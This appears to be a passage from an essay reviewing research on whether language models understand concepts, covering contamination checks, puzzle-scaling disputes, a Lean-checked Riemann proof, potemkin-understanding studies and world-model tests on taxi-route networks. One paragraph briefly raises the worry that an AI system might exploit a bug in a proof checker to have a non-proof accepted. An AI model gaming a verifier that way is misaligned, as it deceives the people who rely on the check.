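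Another method is to change the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add numbers in base nine, which uses only the digits zero to eight. The sum 45 + 36, which is 81 in base ten, is 82 in base nine, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit sums in base ten and much worse in base nine. They also asked it simpler questions, such as which number comes next, to check whether it had understood the changed rule. If a model can count in base nine but not add in it, it has not simply misread the instructions. The drop in accuracy does not show that GPT-4 had only memorised sums in base ten, since most adults carry correctly in base ten and would still make mistakes in base nine until they had practised.

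The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new set, as they would if they had partly memorised the old one. The leading models showed little difference. But new questions of a familiar type can't expose a shortcut that works for the whole type.

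### When failure hides ability

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Likewise, a person who can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head may understand multiplication and be able to do it with pencil and paper. A language model can also fail a test because of the test's conditions rather than a lack of competence.

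Researchers disputed this point in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small stacks reliably but almost never solved ten discs. The models also wrote less working as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, and giving them the solution method hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

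Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as his co-author, soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that long solutions would not fit within the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This is true of the largest puzzles. At about ten tokens a move, 13 discs need 8,191 moves and about 82,000 tokens. But ten discs need only 1,023 moves and about 10,000 tokens, so the limit doesn't explain why Claude failed at that size.

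Occasional wrong moves better explain why scores fall as discs are added to the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.99 will complete the 31 moves for five discs 73% of the time, the 255 moves for eight discs 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten discs about once in 30,000 attempts. Its score collapses even though it is equally good at every move. Lawsen also reported that models could write a correct program to print the moves for 15 discs. That suggests they had the general method, but they might have memorised the program, which is a standard exercise in programming courses.

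The reply's other objection invalidated some of the results. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to these versions as failures. Claude had also failed with three pairs, though, which can cross in 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) retested models on both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable versions, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages.

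The original experiment is therefore good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures by hand, but weak evidence that they didn't understand the procedures. Even a system that understood them might nearly always make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves if it could not check its work.

### Problems without published answers

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models under conditions closer to a physicist's. They asked specialists for research calculations with unpublished, hard-to-guess answers, and collected 50, on topics from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical one would take a world expert a day or less. The models could write and run programs, and in one of two rounds they could also search the web. Astra got 49 right with web access and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also got 46 without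 web access. Each model did each round once. If the problems were a random sample, 49 out of 50 would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%.

Many of the problems were altered tasks. Contributors often took a calculation from a recent paper of their own and changed it so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem concerned a black string, which is similar to a black hole but elongated. The published calculation was for five-dimensional spacetime, and the problem was set in four. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got it wrong. Astra got it right, which it could not have done by copying the formulas from the closest published case.

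Chandra and colleagues could not completely rule out contamination, because some of the specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions. However, the researchers had at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the official solutions. The corrected solutions agreed with Astra's answers. A model that had picked up the specialists' answers would have repeated their errors, so leaked answers can't explain Astra's correct answers, at least in those cases.

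Memory still played a large part. Most models did about as well without the web as with it, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from the literature, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of that literature. Knowing formulas by heart doesn't show that a physicist lacks understanding. The remaining rival explanation is that Astra has an enormous stock of methods and is very good at matching them to problems. A defender of an ability-based account could reply that understanding a calculation is mostly the ability to choose and adapt the right method for an unfamiliar problem. On a model-based account, whether Astra understands the calculation remains open until someone finds out how it matches methods to problems.

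The ability being tested also needs to be defined narrowly. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. They add that, in their experience, current models are poor at choosing interesting problems or changing direction when a problem proves too hard, though they did not measure this. The one problem that no model solved required working backwards from a curve to an equation that would produce it.

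Proofs of open problems are a stronger test, because no answer existed that could have leaked. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed, and it had been open for more than 150 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

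A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted it. Sutherland recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption.

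These checks address an explanation specific to automatic marking, that a system might find a bug in the checker instead of a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says this worry grew as AI models got better at finding bugs, although he had not seen a model try this unless asked to. He wrote one of the two checkers used on the Riemann proof that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Together the checks rule out a lucky guess, a persuasive but faulty argument, and a faulty checker, and the problem's history rules out a memorised proof.

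Trial and error is harder to rule out, because a system that can submit each step to a checker may try many steps and keep those that pass. Blind search could not produce millions of lines this way, because there are too many possible sequences of steps, just as there are too many possible conversations for anyone to build Block's table. Something must have guided the choice of steps, but the successful proof does not show whether it was a grasp of the subject, a vast number of learned associations, or a person.

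Alpöge certainly contributed to the proof. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous case, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the result seems to have needed his expertise, unlike other recent AI proofs. The system that proved the hypothesis was therefore Alpöge and Claude together, so the proof is weaker evidence about Claude alone than Astra's unaided calculations are about Astra. The two also built on existing mathematics, as human mathematicians do. The mathematician Tim Gowers made this point about an earlier AI result, which used difficult human mathematics, though he thought no human should be credited with the solution.

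De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and this one does neither. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, and specialists couldn't make sense of Alpöge's short outline. De Toffoli and Duede's objection is about what mathematicians have gained, and it would hold even if Claude understood every line. But it does point to abilities that the checkers didn't test. Someone who understood the proof could say which steps contain the main ideas, which are routine, and what would fail if one assumption were weaker. A proof found by a machine can still be intelligible to people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have managed to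 unpack an earlier AI proof, of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

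## Testing whether a system can use one concept in several ways

A person who knows what a haiku is can usually define the form, recognise an example, write one, and repair one with a missing line. Examiners normally check only one or two of these abilities and assume the rest. Several recent studies test whether that assumption holds for language models by giving them different tasks that depend on the same concept.

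### Keystone sets and potemkins

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of why short exams work for people. It starts with the set *X* of all strings relevant to a concept, such as every possible definition or example of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to the strings in *X* that are valid on that interpretation and 0 to the others. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations that people might hold, so every member except *f*\* is a possible human misunderstanding.

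A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings for which the following is true:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

In other words, nobody with a mistaken idea of the concept would get everything in *S* right. Suppose that people hold only three ideas of a haiku. Some correctly think its lines have five, seven and five syllables, some think they have five, eight and five, and some think any three-line poem counts as a haiku. A poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a keystone set by itself, because only people with the correct idea would reject it.

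Suppose a model accepts any three-line poem with 17 syllables. It rejects the test poem, which has 18, so it passes the exam. But it would also accept a poem with lines of six, five and six syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and they call each string that such a model gets wrong a *potemkin*. An exam that is valid for people can therefore be invalid for a model that misunderstands the concept in ways people don't.

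Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests of models if models have the same set of possible interpretations as people. A weaker condition would also be enough, namely that every wrong interpretation a model might hold leads to at least one wrong answer in *S*. But an examiner who chose the questions with human misconceptions in mind has no particular reason to expect models to meet this condition.

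The argument is sound, but it is hard to apply because nobody has a complete list of the ways people misunderstand a concept. Even the Force Concept Inventory included a question that many students answered correctly using faulty reasoning.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by testing seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone and then set three kinds of task. For classification, the model had to decide whether something was an example of the concept. For generation, it had to produce an example that met extra conditions, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity". For editing, it had to change a text or a game so that it became an example or stopped being one.

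The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 attempts (94.2%) but did much worse at using them. The potemkin rate is the share of questions about using a concept that a model gets wrong after defining it correctly. This share is doubled for tasks where guessing would succeed half the time. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

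Only the classification rate is doubled. The models therefore got 27.5% of the classification questions wrong, compared with 40% of the generation and editing tasks, so classification was the easiest of the three. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling inflates the results and makes them harder to interpret. But the post halves all three rates, which makes the models look better at generation and editing than they were.

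Doubling the error rate gives the share of yes-or-no questions the model had to guess, if it knew the answers to the rest. A model that guessed on 55% of the questions would get half of those wrong, an error rate of 27.5%, and doubling that gives 0.55. But the theory describes a model with a definite, mistaken interpretation, which isn't guessing, so the raw error rate is safer to quote.

A more serious objection in the LessWrong post is that people can also memorise a definition without being able to use it. Several physics graduate students interviewed by Hestenes could state Archimedes' principle but couldn't explain why things float, so a definition alone is not a keystone for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this problem and ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly to pass the keystone. With this added requirement, its results on ten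 further questions improved only modestly.

They did not give the tasks to people, and some of the tasks look hard. One game-theory prompt called for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). Someone who understood Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong on a first try. Gemini 2.0 got only 18% of the game-theory classification questions wrong but failed every generation task, though it had at most nine of these, one for each concept.

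For psychological biases, the pattern was the opposite. Models got between 31% and 41% of the classification questions wrong but failed no more than 27% of the generation tasks. The classification questions were about posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements about whether a post shows, for example, naive cynicism. The results show that a correct definition from these models was poor evidence that they could complete the other tasks. Without human results, we can't tell whether a correct definition from a person would be better evidence.

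A wrong answer might come from a stable misconception or from an interpretation of the concept that changes between tasks. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own output and asked whether it was an example of the concept. If a model's misconception were consistent, its judgments would always match its original labels. On average, the judgments and labels conflicted in 11% of cases (0.22 when doubled so that random answers score 1). The rate ranged from 32% for GPT-4o to under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

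This test needs no answer key, so it can't detect a misconception that a model applies consistently. In another automated test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had answered correctly. They then graded their answers, along with versions into which they had tried to introduce an error. o3-mini's grades were not as expected 33% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat such rates as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve a wrong answer. However, a model can also fail by making a calculation mistake or by not managing to introduce an error, so some of the 33% may have little to do with the concept.

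### Five uses of one rule

Definitions of well-known concepts are common on the internet, so a model can learn to recite them. A test can avoid this problem by using rules that the model has to work out for itself, as in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

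Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, added five other uses of the rule to 400 of these puzzles:

- *Definition*: write a program that carries out the transformation.
- *Classification*: judge which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule, with all five judgments correct.
- *Generation*: produce a new pair that follows the rule.
- *Editing*: repair a pair that breaks the rule.
- *Inversion*: given an "after" grid, find a "before" grid that would lead to it.

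Programs check all the answers, so the scores don't depend on human markers. Beger and colleagues tested three proprietary models and two whose trained weights are public, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. They tested each use in a separate conversation and ran every test twice. They also wrote 50 new puzzles, because some of the models had probably seen the public ones in training. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model got right.

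| Model | New grid, public puzzles | All five uses, public puzzles | All five if independent | New grid, new puzzles | All five uses, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17 | 2 |

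On the public puzzles, the proprietary models solved 84–89% in the usual way, but the five models passed all five uses on only 21–58%. Much of this gap arises because a model has to pass five tests instead of one. GPT-5.4 passed the separate uses between 74% and 85% of the time. If its successes had been independent, it would have passed all five on 34% of the puzzles, which is the product of those rates. It passed all five on 46.6%. Every model did better than independence would predict, as we would expect if some puzzles are easier than others for every use. A drop from 84% to 47% is therefore compatible with a model that is about as good at each use as at the original task and makes occasional mistakes in all of them.

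The arithmetic doesn't explain why the ranking changes. Gemini and Claude were almost level on the original task, but Gemini was 21 points ahead on all five uses. Kimi had the lowest score on the original task but scored nearly twice as high as MiniMax on all five. The usual ARC score would mislead a buyer about which of these models was better at using the rules.

Beger and colleagues also checked whether asking five kinds of question exposes failures more often than asking one kind five times. It did so only slightly more often for GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where the model had already passed all five uses. They tested each use ten more times, and found at least one failure in 25.5% of trials that covered the five uses once each, compared with 20.2% of trials that repeated a single use five times. The difference is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5 points, but when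 they left out generation, the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%.

In the repeats, GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles, although it had passed all of them before. It passed about 70% of the rounds. If its chance of passing a round had been 70% on every puzzle, it would probably have passed all ten rounds on at most one puzzle, but it did so on five. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles.

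No model passed all five uses on more than 8% of the new puzzles, partly because the models often failed to find the rule at all. The human comparison is limited. Beger and colleagues kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the correct grid, and they didn't test people on the other five uses. The definition task is also hard to score because a few examples rarely determine a rule completely. When Beger and colleagues checked the models' programs for the public puzzles against a broader version of each rule, only about 3% passed. They consider the broader version unfair because nobody could infer it from the examples, but the result shows how much the score depends on which rule counts as correct.

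The classification results are more troubling. Some of the wrong pairs on the new puzzles came from people's failed attempts, and the puzzle's author designed others to look plausible. Claude accepted 65% of these pairs, and GPT-5.4, the best model at this task, accepted 47%. They were much better at rejecting most kinds of computer-generated error. A model with only a rough version of a rule could reject a pair that looks nothing like the examples, so plausible wrong pairs are a better test of whether it has the rule exactly right.

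### Do models contradict rules they have stated?

Beger and colleagues make the stronger claim that models' answers contradict rules the models have correctly stated. They selected cases in which a model had written a program that solved the puzzle's examples, and compared the program with the model's answers in other tasks. On the public puzzles, correct answers agreed with the program 99.1% of the time, but incorrect answers agreed only 21.1% of the time, which they call direct evidence for the claim.

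The contrast between those two percentages mostly results from how they are defined. If a program correctly classifies a pair as following the rule, any wrong answer about that pair has to disagree with the program. A wrong answer can agree with it only where the program departs from the official rule, or where the answer fails for some other reason, such as copying an example. Wrong answers would therefore rarely agree with the program even if the models hardly ever made mistakes.

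After writing a correct program for a public puzzle, the models still got 7% of classifications, 16% of generated pairs and 10% of inversions wrong, according to the published counts. Excluding wrong answers that agreed with the program leaves real conflicts in about 7%, 10% and 5% of cases. On the new puzzles, the corresponding rates are about 17%, 29% and 23%, although these figures come from only 128 programs. Models therefore often fail to use a rule that they can program, especially when the puzzle is unfamiliar.

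It is less clear whether this counts as the models contradicting themselves. Each task was a separate conversation, so a model classifying pairs could not see the program it had written. It had to infer the rule again and may have inferred a different one. GPT-5.4's results changed a lot even between identical runs. It passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both. To test whether a model fails to apply a rule it has stated, researchers would need to show the model its own program and then ask about new pairs.

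A simpler experiment of that kind suggests that the best models would do well. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on 1,244 questions whose prompts redefined a familiar term. GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition 99.8% of the time and the less capable GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0% of the time. Following a one-line definition is much easier than applying a grid transformation, so Astra's score doesn't establish how well it would do with ARC.

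Low reasoning effort may also have lowered the models' scores. Beger and colleagues mostly used low settings to save money, and when they turned off Claude's reasoning altogether, its score on all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. More reasoning would probably raise the scores, but perhaps not to near 100%. In *BabyTheorist* (2026), the newer GPT-5.6 Sol used high effort on a different set of grid puzzles and got only 51–64% right at the easiest level. In one wrong answer, it moved an object in the correct direction by the wrong distance. The researchers point out that the model could have made such an error by inferring the wrong rule or by applying the right one carelessly.

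### Right answers from unintended rules

Asking a model to state its rule is one way to separate those possibilities. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to give a rule along with each answer on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They then sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect.

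In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples by coincidence, since the numbers were only a way to write the grids as text.

With text input, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. The 7% is uncertain because 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. People also saw the grids as coloured pictures, and might have used number patterns too if they had seen rows of digits.

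An unintended rule that fits every example isn't necessarily a sign of poor understanding, but the results for o3 suggest that marking models down for such rules doesn't just penalize them for not thinking like people. Combining the accuracy figures with the rule categories shows that o3 produced the correct grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. The figures for Gemini are almost the same. The intended rules were better at predicting the next case, which matters on any account of understanding.

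When the models received the puzzles as images, the grid scores instead understated how often they found the intended rule. Gemini got only 5.8% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles. For o3, the figures were 29.2% and 40.0%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so their scores partly reflected errors in reading the images.

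All this assumes that a stated rule is related to how the model got its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. This is good evidence that the rule describes the answer, but not that the model followed the rule to get it. The rules also varied between runs. When each model attempted 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of the puzzles.

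Testing a model's rule on more cases avoids having to trust what the model writes about it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids instead of three. The best open-weight model they tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either knew a puzzle's rule and always applied it correctly or had no idea, the two figures would be about equal. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten only 1% of the time. The models were between these extremes. They either had rules that worked on only some of a puzzle's grids or applied correct rules unreliably.

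Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of the puzzles grouped more by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by concept, such as "inside and outside". A model may therefore solve the puzzles without organising them by the concept the test designer had in mind.

### Agreement between producing and judging

Mancoridis's incoherence test is part of wider research on whether models accept their own work. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) found that even the best models of the time often gave an answer and then rejected it. Developers care about this because many AI systems now check their own output, for instance by writing code and then reviewing it.

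Even a system that understands a concept will probably do better on some of these tests than on others. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list, which psychologists have long studied in people. Checking the solution to a puzzle can also be much easier than finding it. Sometimes, though, producing something is the easier task. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study in which GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about text and images that AI had generated. This is more surprising, because a person who can write a passage can normally answer questions about it.

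Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how consistently ten models used 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then tried to answer it. They adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this test, but 0.96 on another, in which it listed attributes that a concept does not have and then checked the list. A single consistency score for a model can therefore hide large differences between tasks.

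Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on medical exam questions. The relationship is statistically significant (*p* = 0.036), but it depends on differences between only ten models. Individual models did not make noticeably more mistakes on the concepts they used more consistently. One possible explanation is that some models tend to approve whatever they are shown, which would raise their consistency scores without improving their answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate this tendency from real consistency.

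Consistency still helps predict whether an individual answer is correct. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each finance question, for example with the options reordered or the wording changed. The models were wrong on about 6% of the questions they answered highly consistently, compared with 34% of the rest. But they were highly consistent on about 90% of the questions, so 60% of all their wrong answers were in that group. In most of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

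Developers can also train models for consistency. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes a method that raised the correlation between a model's preferences when writing answers and its judgments when checking them by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method. The training also made the model better at preferring correct answers when writing. But after this training, a model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence that it has the concept right.

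## Inferring a world model from a system's predictions

The tests in the previous section compare a model's answers about a single concept. Researchers can make the same comparison across a whole domain, such as the streets of a city. If a system has a world model of the city, its predictions about different journeys should all fit one map. Researchers can check this without examining the system's internals.

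*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two such tests for domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a board game, the state is the position on the board. For a taxi, it is the current intersection and the destination. A history is the sequence of moves so far, and a continuation is a sequence that might follow.

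Researchers had usually counted how often a model's top prediction for the next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues show that a program can score well on this measure without keeping track of the board. Their example is a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A model can therefore be nearly always right while having recovered almost nothing about the game, although it would have recovered the rules if it allowed exactly the legal moves in every position.

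### Same state, different state

Suppose a small town has six intersections, and every street runs one way, either east or south:

```
A → B → C
↓   ↓   ↓
D → E → F
```

The *compression* test uses pairs of histories that end in the same state. For example, a taxi starting at A reaches E whether it drives east and then south or south and then east. A model passes on a pair if it allows the same continuations after both histories.

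The *distinction* test uses histories that end in different states. A taxi can turn east or south from both A and B, so the next turn alone can't distinguish them. The shortest continuations that are legal only from A are east-east, east-south-east and south-east-east. If a model allows the first two only from A but treats the third the same way in both places, it has found two of the three real differences, so its recall is 2/3. If it also allows south-south only from A, although that route doesn't exist, two of the three differences in its predictions are real, so its precision is also 2/3.

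### The taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues used the pick-up and drop-off points of real Manhattan taxi rides to create sequences of directions on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes. In the detour test, they replaced some of a network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random and checked whether it still completed a valid route.

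| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first network found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places, but changing one turn in a hundred made almost a third of its routes fail. The network trained on random routes was far more robust, probably because those routes passed through many different places.

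The network may be better than its compression score of 0.50 suggests. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and failed the pair if even one was mismatched. They counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. If mismatches were spread evenly, a network would score 0.50 when only about 2.3% of its continuations were mismatched, because 0.977³⁰ is about 0.5.

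Vafa and colleagues had this network generate 6,400 routes to draw the map implied by its predictions. Their program used real streets wherever a route allowed it and added a new street only when a turn was illegal. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they took valid routes and randomly relabelled turns at the network's error rate. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network did not simply have the right map and make occasional errors.

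They also tested two networks that other researchers had trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Both did well on older tests. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and the one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98. The second score shows that the tests are not impossibly strict, at least for a game that lasts no more than 60 moves.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tests chess networks adversarially, by searching for legal games that lead a network to predict an illegal next move. This can expose errors that random sampling would rarely find, but it tests only whether the network's predictions are legal, so a network that never predicted most legal moves could still pass.

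### Whether the taxi network lacked a map

The compression test assumes that a network treats two histories differently because it has failed to recognise that they lead to the same place. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) checked this assumption in *World Modeling in Transformers* by examining the activations of the network trained on random routes.

Beckmann and colleagues found a pattern of activations for each intersection that showed when the taxi was there. For 99.6% of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. The network also used the patterns to choose turns. In 200 test cases, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection one turn from the destination. In 93% of these cases, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from that intersection, compared with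 8% when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection.

The model made illegal turns mainly because it lost track of its position, although its map was accurate. Its patterns for different intersections overlap, and late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the correct intersection becomes weak enough that another intersection's signal can influence the next turn. Such rides were rare in training. The routes used to build the impossible map connected places a median of 32 moves apart, whereas training rides started 9 moves from their destination. Vafa and colleagues' control did not rule out this explanation, because randomly relabelling turns doesn't reproduce the errors of a driver who is mistaken about his location.

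Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories from the compression test, including 94 that failed it. In every pair, the network's activations after both histories showed the same, correct intersection. The mismatches arose later, when the continuation took the network into unfamiliar conditions. Longer continuations lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still had the right position at the start of nearly all of them.

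A failed pair is therefore weak evidence that a network did not recognise the shared state. This network failed about half its pairs while apparently recognising the state in all of them. Even a network that always failed would fail only about twice as often, so by the odds formula one failed pair shifts the odds by a factor of two at most. Many failures together are stronger evidence. The two networks trained on shortest routes failed at least 90% of their pairs, and Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections with 90% accuracy from the networks' activations. However, a different probe in the original study recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time even in those networks, so not all the internal evidence counts against them.

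Chen and colleagues cite the impossible map as a challenge to the claim that the taxi network had model-based understanding. Beckmann and colleagues' findings make this challenge much weaker, because the map came from the one network that turned out to have an accurate internal map. The original result still matters on an ability-based account, since a driver who gets lost on long, unfamiliar journeys lacks an ability even if he has a good mental map. Strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout a ride raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of its position therefore explains much of the network's trouble, though perhaps not all.

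The failures also depend on training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the same random routes for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary training, the compression score was 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid when random detours replaced 75% of turns. When they also trained a network to predict its own next internal state, the figures rose to 0.71 and 95%. A third method had a compression score of only 0.32, but 87% of its routes were valid with the same detours, slightly more than with ordinary training. Compression therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a network will handle detours.

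### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), published a year after the taxi study, proposed a test of how a model learns something new. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some ways of extrapolating from limited data over others. Someone who knows the small town's map and learns that "east, south" earns a taxi driver a bonus would expect "south, east" to earn it too, since both routes end at E, but someone who had only memorised sequences of turns would have no reason to expect this.

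The probe has five steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which specifies the state that each history leads to.
2. Make up a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state, for example by randomly assigning 0 or 1 to each intersection.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on it, which means training the network a little further on the new task.
4. Record the copy's predictions for histories outside the dataset.
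5. Repeat with many datasets, and compare the predictions for pairs of histories.

When the answers are 0 or 1, two quantities summarise the results:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Both matter, because a network that always predicted 0 would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. When answers are continuous, they compare the network with an *oracle*, a simple learner that receives the true state. If the network extrapolates from the state, its predictions for two histories should be similar whenever the oracle's are.

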